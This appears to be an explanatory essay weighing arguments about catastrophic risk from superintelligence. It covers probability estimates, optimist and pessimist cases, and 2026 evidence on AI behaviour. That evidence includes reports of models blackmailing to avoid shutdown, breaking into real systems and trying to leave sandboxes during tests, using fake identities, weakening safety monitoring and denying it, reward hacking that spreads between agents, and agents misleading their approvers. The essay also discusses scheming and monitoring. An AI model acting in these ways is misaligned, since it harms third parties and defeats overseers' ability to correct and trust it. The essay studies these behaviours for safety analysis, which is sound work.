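Practice on weaker systems helps only if its lessons still apply to stronger ones. Scher and colleagues think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Bostrom describes how this could happen with a machine whose goal is to calculate pi. It would cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, and destroy them once it expected that to produce more. Years of good behaviour would therefore be no evidence that it would keep cooperating. The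 failures people saw and corrected in the meantime would come from systems too weak or too careless to wait for a better opportunity.

A warning also has to lead to action. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, and emissions are still a problem. Carlsmith worries that cautious companies would fall behind reckless ones if safe systems cost more or did less. He also thinks there would be less time to learn from mistakes if AI were doing the research that improves AI.

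People would have to avoid an irreversible failure with every new generation of superintelligent systems, not only the first. If each generation carried an independent 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 18%. The 2% is invented, and the risk would probably fall as people gained experience.

How convincing you find these arguments depends largely on how suddenly you expect AI to improve. If it improves gradually and companies share what they learn, the first system that could overpower humanity will closely resemble others that people have already studied. In an intelligence explosion, people may not have studied anything so similar before that system appears.

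### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they would gain from power over people, but they need not be superintelligent. To quantify the argument, he estimates the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the ones before it are true.

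| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
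| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Two of his probability estimates are low mainly because he expects people to respond. He gives only 40% to the premise about building safe systems, partly because he thinks tests will reveal many problems before release. He also gives 40% to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power. That much damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but would fall far short of ending human control.

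Small changes to the probabilities of the premises have a large effect on the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four middle premises doubles it to about 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain, while leaving the premises about danger unchanged, gives nearly the same figure. Treating those two as certain is easier in 2026 than it was in 2021. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

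Some critics think that estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument makes it look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so the estimate falls as the number of steps rises. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can give a six-step argument at most 53%, and at most 28% if the same argument is split into twelve steps.

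People also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. That gives each a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, almost three times as high, because one failure suggests that alignment is hard, which makes the others more likely. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is supposed to account for this by assuming that the previous premises hold, but people find that difficult in practice.

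A catastrophe could also happen if some of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore says the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He has two doubts that point towards a lower risk. The first is that the story is a very specific picture of the future, and such pictures are usually wrong. The second is that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

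### Near-certain disaster, or too large a chance

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They think people could still avoid this by refusing to build it or by first finding much better methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider most of AI's future very hard to predict, but think it is easy to predict that people would lose control of a superhuman system by default.

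It is hard to get from the four premises to near-certainty. If the argument needs four independent steps, each has to be about 99% likely for the conclusion to be 95% likely. The steps aren't really independent, which helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but there are serious objections to several of them. It is reasonable to doubt that training usually produces bad aims, or that a system with bad aims would usually win.

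Collier's *More Was Possible* finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and says it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the book's definition of intelligence assumes its conclusion. That criticism would be fair if someone defined intelligence as the power to get whatever you want. Carlsmith avoids the problem by using the word only for abilities like planning and learning, and treating whether those abilities would be enough to defeat people as a separate question.

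Hinton and Bengio draw a weaker conclusion, that the chance of disaster is too large to ignore. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, but that nobody knows how to estimate it properly (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿*, 2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Hinton also said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away but now thinks it may be ten years away or less. In October he put the chance at 10–20% over the next few decades.

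Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected to such numbers in September. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that Huang called predictions of doom "hurtful", and Huang has also said that Hinton's figure is not based on science or research. Hinton largely agrees about the figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He says he uses numbers to make people see that the risk is serious. Huang's objection would apply equally to a confident estimate of zero. Nvidia also sells most of its chips to companies racing to build more powerful AI.

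Axios also shows how widely the guesses vary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%. LeCun thinks disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem.

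Bengio puts less weight on any particular number. Scher and colleagues note that in 2023 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophe. In the May interview he said that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' current approaches will fail, and that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists loss of control as one of three kinds of catastrophe, alongside destructive use by weak groups and the concentration of power among strong ones.

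### From uncertainty to action

Anyone who thinks a bad outcome is a real possibility has reason not to assume a good one. Hinton compares the risk to a car that has a 10% chance of rolling over. You wouldn't get in, even though the journey would probably be fine.

If the orthogonality thesis were the whole argument, it would be reasonable not to worry, because the thesis establishes only a logical possibility, and almost anything is logically possible. The other premises describe how things could go wrong starting from the way companies build AI now. Critics have found weak points in this account but haven't shown that it can't happen.

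The size of the risk matters more when deciding how much to give up to reduce it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and a year of independent testing would reduce it to 4%. If a catastrophe would destroy everything that a good outcome offers, the testing is worthwhile as long as the delay loses less than about 1% of that value. If the risk started at 1% and testing cut it to 0.8%, the limit would be about 0.2%. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of five can therefore agree on precautions that sacrifice little but disagree about those that sacrifice more.

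Scher and colleagues want an expensive precaution: an international halt to work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify it, even for someone who rejects the near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a good argument for strict precautions, but it doesn't by itself show that a halt is the best precaution, since governments regulate nuclear power stations without banning them all.

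Hinton compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and wants governments to have independent experts test AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton has also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Bengio is working on a way to train AI to estimate whether statements are true instead of imitating people or trying to please them, and he believes such a system would have no hidden goals. But he doesn't think a technical fix would be enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

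## The case for expecting a good outcome

Some people expect superintelligence to go well because they think training will give AI good aims. Others think people will hand work over slowly enough to keep control, or that companies will build obedient systems because customers want them. Many optimists are also impressed by how much there is to gain. Few of the best-known ones think a good outcome will come without effort.

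### More control than parents have

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training an AI with raising a child. Most children turn out reasonably kind, even though their parents can't reach into their brains and must rely on example, reward and punishment. Developers have more control over an AI, since they can read every number in its neural network, control everything it sees, and reset it to repeat an experiment exactly. Byrnes (2023) quotes much of the essay and responds to it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

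They can also change the numbers directly with gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts each number in whichever direction improves the network's score. Belrose and Pope think this would get rid of secret plots, because any part of a network that was planning a murder would add nothing to the score, and gradient descent would gradually turn it to something more useful.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, agrees that developers can see and change an AI's internal numbers but doubts that this settles much. He argues that designers can probably work out quite quickly why an aeroplane tends to pitch left in low air pressure, while a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades. He also points out that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, and he expects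 the most powerful AI to learn more like a brain than like today's language models. Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay that the case doesn't depend on language models, only on developers being able to adjust the system's internals directly.

Nate Soares doubts that AI's good behaviour so far is much evidence of how it will behave later. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he compares the optimists to someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce and is pleased with the results. Squirrels wouldn't use birth control until they were clever enough to invent it, so the fact that they reproduce now doesn't show that they would keep doing so if they became smarter.

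A reliable method also helps only if people use it. Byrnes expects some people to build AI with strong desires because they want to win a war, get rich or just see what happens, and others to do so because they feel it is wrong to create minds that exist only to serve. Any estimate of the total risk has to account for these people, so 1% looks low even if Belrose and Pope are right about the technology.

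### Counting possible aims

Belrose and Pope have also attacked a common reason for expecting AI to have bad aims. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the example that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals is compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably end up with a goal outside that fraction unless something about training favours it. Carlsmith has used a similar argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other aims later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific one, so in that sense there are more possible schemers.

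Belrose and Pope (2024) answer the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They take an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. Each of the other problems has one right answer and 19,998 wrong ones within the possible range, so almost every rule that fits the 992 examples gets nearly all the other problems wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should have learned one of those rules, but it learned to add numbers it had never seen.

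Other researchers deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training started nearby and reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the assumption that every possibility is equally likely unless we know otherwise. That assumption works for the six faces of a die, because people make dice so that each face is equally likely, but it fails for the angles at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

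The best replies accept that networks generalise but deny that this refutes the counting argument. Byrnes, building on a comment by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, says we should count settings of the network. Simple rules such as addition leave many of a network's numbers free to vary, so far more settings produce them, and by a correct count we should expect the network to learn to add. By the same count, we might still expect schemers. New problems would also expose a network that had learned the wrong rule for addition, but a capable schemer would answer them correctly because doing so serves its plan.

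A small experiment from 2023 is more encouraging. An AI trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level had learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. The AI could have learned a strange rule that also fit those games, but it didn't. However, the fix depended on someone noticing the mistake, which was easy in this game but would be much harder with an AI that is hiding something.

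Both sides have claimed too much. Nobody knows how to weight the possible aims, so counting them can't show that training usually produces schemers. But rejecting that bad argument doesn't bring the probability of scheming down to 0.1%. To justify a figure that low, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence that training avoids scheming, and they give this only briefly. One of their reasons is that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. This is much less convincing now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Byrnes grants that the counting argument means little for systems that can't yet scheme, and isn't sure it's a good way to think about today's language models.

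*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares more broadly for relying on an analogy with evolution and offering no theory that data could refute. That is a fair criticism of anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, and equally of anyone who is nearly certain that superintelligence will be safe.

### Researchers who became more hopeful

In early 2025, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, was getting nervous. Companies were training models much harder by rewarding them for success, and several of the new models lied or cheated. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he says in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) "didn't age well". Over the following months, each new Claude model behaved better in tests where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut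 down, but some fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated this kind of behaviour.

Others have shifted further towards optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

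People who expect a good outcome give two main reasons. First, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether an AI that learned by trial and error could ever understand human values, but language models seem to have picked up much of that understanding from human writing. Second, progress has been fairly smooth, so developers can make mistakes and learn from them instead of having to succeed on the first attempt.

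Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default*, describes current models as nice and somewhat naive. In one well-known test, a model acting as a trader used inside information and then covered it up. He thinks it was trying to please managers who had hinted that they wanted this. When the instructions clearly encouraged or forbade such behaviour, the model nearly always complied. If models were merely too weak to attempt a takeover, he argues, they should also be too weak to hide the wish for one, yet he had seen no sign of it in their written reasoning. This is a good argument about the models of 2025, but it gets weaker as models get better at hiding things.

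Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that the hardest parts are still to come. One reader replied that we have already learned something important about those parts, because artificial minds have turned out to resemble a crowd of humans more than a ruthless optimiser. That counts against the older predictions of disaster, but it is weaker evidence about future systems whose abilities come mostly from trial and error.

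Leike himself says that researchers are still working on "easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. He calls aligning a system whose actions they can't follow an unsolved problem. His plan is to have AI solve it. If people can build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it, it can work out how to align its successors.

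The plan depends on judging research that has no clear right answer, and Leike says his team made little progress on such tasks despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. A reader of his essay added that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time will all miss it less than 1% of the time, but three copies of the same AI might all miss it 20% of the time.

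Better behaviour may also fail to keep up with wider use. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are also better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks, incidents still rise fivefold, and the tasks may also matter more.

Three years ago, Yoshua Bengio felt "desperate" about where AI was going. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that he has become more hopeful "by a big margin" because of his work on "Scientist AI", a form of AI with no goals of its own that could also monitor AI that has goals. But most leading companies aren't using this method, and he admits that few people who work on catastrophic risks share his confidence.

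### Handing over power slowly

Even an AI with bad aims needs some way to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, which would give people time to decide what it may do and to withdraw permission when it does badly. Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else, because training one takes enormous amounts of money and models improve fairly slowly during training. Sam Altman also expects gradual change, writing in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*).

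Smooth progress helps only if people have time to learn from each step. Suppose a company releases a new generation of AI every four months, and its AI then makes research ten times as fast. Each generation might differ from the last no more than before, but people would have about 12 days to study it. AI could help them study it, but they would then be relying on the systems under investigation.

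Slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't help much either if the AI companies adopted AI quickly. They have the chips, the models and the staff most willing to let AI take over their work. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Leike agrees that the process has begun and worries there may not be much time to learn how to align superintelligence.

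### What companies get paid for

Nobody wants to buy an AI that ignores instructions or steals from its owner. A company that sold one would lose customers and face lawsuits, so companies have a financial reason to work on alignment. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning wouldn't be worth much money if networks didn't generalise roughly as people want.

This incentive is real, but it works best on faults that customers can see. Customers can tell when an AI has deleted the wrong files, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a polite and useful system would stay loyal if it had the chance to escape. A system that would stay loyal and one that wouldn't would sell equally well, and if one of them flattered its users, it might sell better.

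The law also gives companies too weak a reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could halve the risk of a $20 trillion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $10 billion on tests. The tests would save the public $100 billion on average but save the company's owners at most $5 billion, so a company that cared only about profit would skip them.

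Competition adds to the problem. Bengio told Goldman that companies feel they have to stay at the front to do any good, and that this encourages them to think of their work as beneficial. He had said earlier that they were spending heavily on AI agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation. Transformer reports that he thinks they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to levels people accept from nuclear reactors. Garriga-Alonso, who trusts the models more than most people do, still lists economic incentives among the dangers he would work on next.

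### What there is to gain

The large potential benefits of superintelligence affect how much risk is worth taking, but they aren't evidence that those benefits will be achieved. They also affect how much harm a delay would do, since people who might have been cured would die in the meantime.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known account of the benefits. His main prediction is that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

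| Area | Possible gain | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections | Delivery to the poorest countries as well as discovery |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths both down by 95% or more | AI that designs and directs experiments as well as analysing data |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Treatments that slow ageing itself |
| Poor countries | Economies growing by 20% a year | Good economic decisions and rapid spread of new technology |

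Amodei chose tenfold because he thinks other factors limit what intelligence can achieve, such as how fast cells grow and the rules people set. Clinical trials are one such limit, but he argues that they take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines in under a year.

His case for longer lives is less convincing. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But much of that gain came from preventing child deaths, and few people have ever lived past 110. Researchers also couldn't confirm a lifespan of 150 within ten years, so they would need a reliable way to measure ageing without waiting for people to die.

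Amodei calls the 20% annual growth figure a dream scenario. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. If income per person grew by 20% a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's level today. If instead the total economy grew by 20% a year and the population by 2.5%, income per person would reach a little under $10,000 after ten years. China grew at about 10% a year for three decades, one of the fastest rises in history.

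Some critics think Amodei expects too little of AI. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years after it passes them. The commenter sees no reason for progress to stop there. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because extra intelligence has diminishing returns. If he is wrong about that, both the benefits and the dangers could arrive sooner, and people might not have the several years he expects in which they can still keep up.

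Altman's essay is less specific. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and suggests that AI might do a decade of research in a year or even a month. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear but thinks the world will get rich fast enough to consider new policies in response. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complains that Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine, when by default it clearly won't be. Altman does set conditions, though. He wants companies to solve alignment first, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no one person, company or country controls too much of it.

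Amodei is more explicit about the conditions. In his January essay, he rejects both the idea that AI can't turn against people and the idea that it inevitably will. He thinks the odds are good "if we act decisively and carefully". That fits with his estimate of up to a 25% chance of catastrophe.

Smaller effects could also be mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

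MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect benefits on Amodei's scale, including enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. But they argue, against a common view, that the outcome depends on more than alignment. A century's worth of new technology arriving in a few years would also bring new weapons, disputes over resources in space and questions about the rights of digital minds. People could ask an aligned superintelligence for help with many of these problems, but some would arise before it existed, and some early decisions would be hard to reverse.

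## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, so people on both sides look for clues in current AI. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers, and some deceived people while doing so. But in tests, the best new models cheated far less than most others, and AI agents found ways to reduce several known faults in other models. Most of these findings fit both views, so they are weaker evidence about superintelligence than they first appear.

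### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were asked to find a secret on a fictional target machine and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

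The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an account. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that systems would gather resources in pursuit of almost any goal, and the search for money is a small example.

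Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the break-ins mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

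Another model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but when researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

Anthropic found no sign in these cases that a model had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal of its own. The results were worse in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

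Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. ABC News reported two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which various developers' agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception.

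Lists like these don't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as its four, but few of those transcripts gave a model both an impossible task and an opportunity to misbehave. When Anthropic simulated that situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving someone. The company also tested how often models tried to get out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

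| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on severe harm, so the improvement mostly reflects how badly Mythos 5 did. The percentages are probably too high, because the AI running each simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had first written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

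Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, but a gap in the released model's training probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version more usable, so the company released that one, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on such tasks cut the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. The fault was therefore at least partly fixable, but a company that takes alignment seriously had chosen the more convenient model, much as critics of commercial incentives would expect.

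### Cheating, alone and in groups

Break-ins are rare, but reward hacking, or fooling a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly, is common enough to measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat when given ordinary jobs. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

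OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The strongest models have some of the lowest rates, so cheating does not simply increase with ability.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

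These tests mostly involve one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in large teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break an explicit rule by writing code just to pass the test.

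When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not prevent it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

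Cheating was also fairly easy to discourage. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings. Cheating mostly didn't carry over to a new agent that had only the previous agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. That is a very good result, but it is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, and every problem had the same kind of fault. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

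A company that tests one agent and finds that it rarely cheats can't assume that a thousand copies working together will behave just as well. This matters if superintelligence comes from large teams of AI systems doing research, as the forecasters who predict the earliest dates expect.

### Repairing known faults

The best evidence for optimism comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers picked ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce it by retraining a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents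 to check that any improvement was genuine.

The top-scoring methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to suggest methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got one attempt while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

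Another of their experiments is closer to what people would need for superintelligence. Jan Leike's plan is for AI to align its own successors, and here Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

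Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by the automated researchers themselves in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In eight of these, the agents tried to mislead the AI that approved each proposal. None of them affected the reported results. The team notes that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection and warns that others might.

AI does much worse when no benchmark can show how good a piece of safety research is. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested the kind of judgement that Leike's plan relies on by asking models to choose the better of two research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the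 test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

In October 2026 Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage the systems monitoring it in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its own grading. The result counts against the idea that any capable model will attack its monitoring when it gets the chance. How much we can infer from it about a stronger model depends on whether Argon could tell it was being tested.

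### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August, Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR gave its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

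Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

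METR's reason matters more for superintelligence than any single incident does. A system that is too weak to take over can't do so whatever its aims, but a superintelligence might be strong enough. If limited ability is what keeps today's risk low, that protection will shrink as AI improves, and AI appears to be improving faster than before, by METR's own measurements. Concluding that a superintelligence would be safe would require good evidence that its aims are safe or that people could contain it, and METR found the present evidence on both unconvincing.

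### Which findings favour which view

Pessimists think training usually gives a capable system aims its developers would object to, while optimists think developers who try hard can usually give a system good enough aims.

| Finding from 2026 | If training usually gives bad aims | If good aims are achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break rules to finish tasks | Expected | Expected while flawed training still rewards it |
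| Developers reduce faults they can measure | Expected, since visible faults are the easy ones | Expected |
| Assessments find no goals beyond the assigned task | Expected from models that are weak or good at hiding them | Expected |
| The strongest models cheat least | Somewhat surprising, unless they recognise tests | Expected |
| Mythos 5 passed its checks and then did serious harm | Expected | Somewhat surprising |

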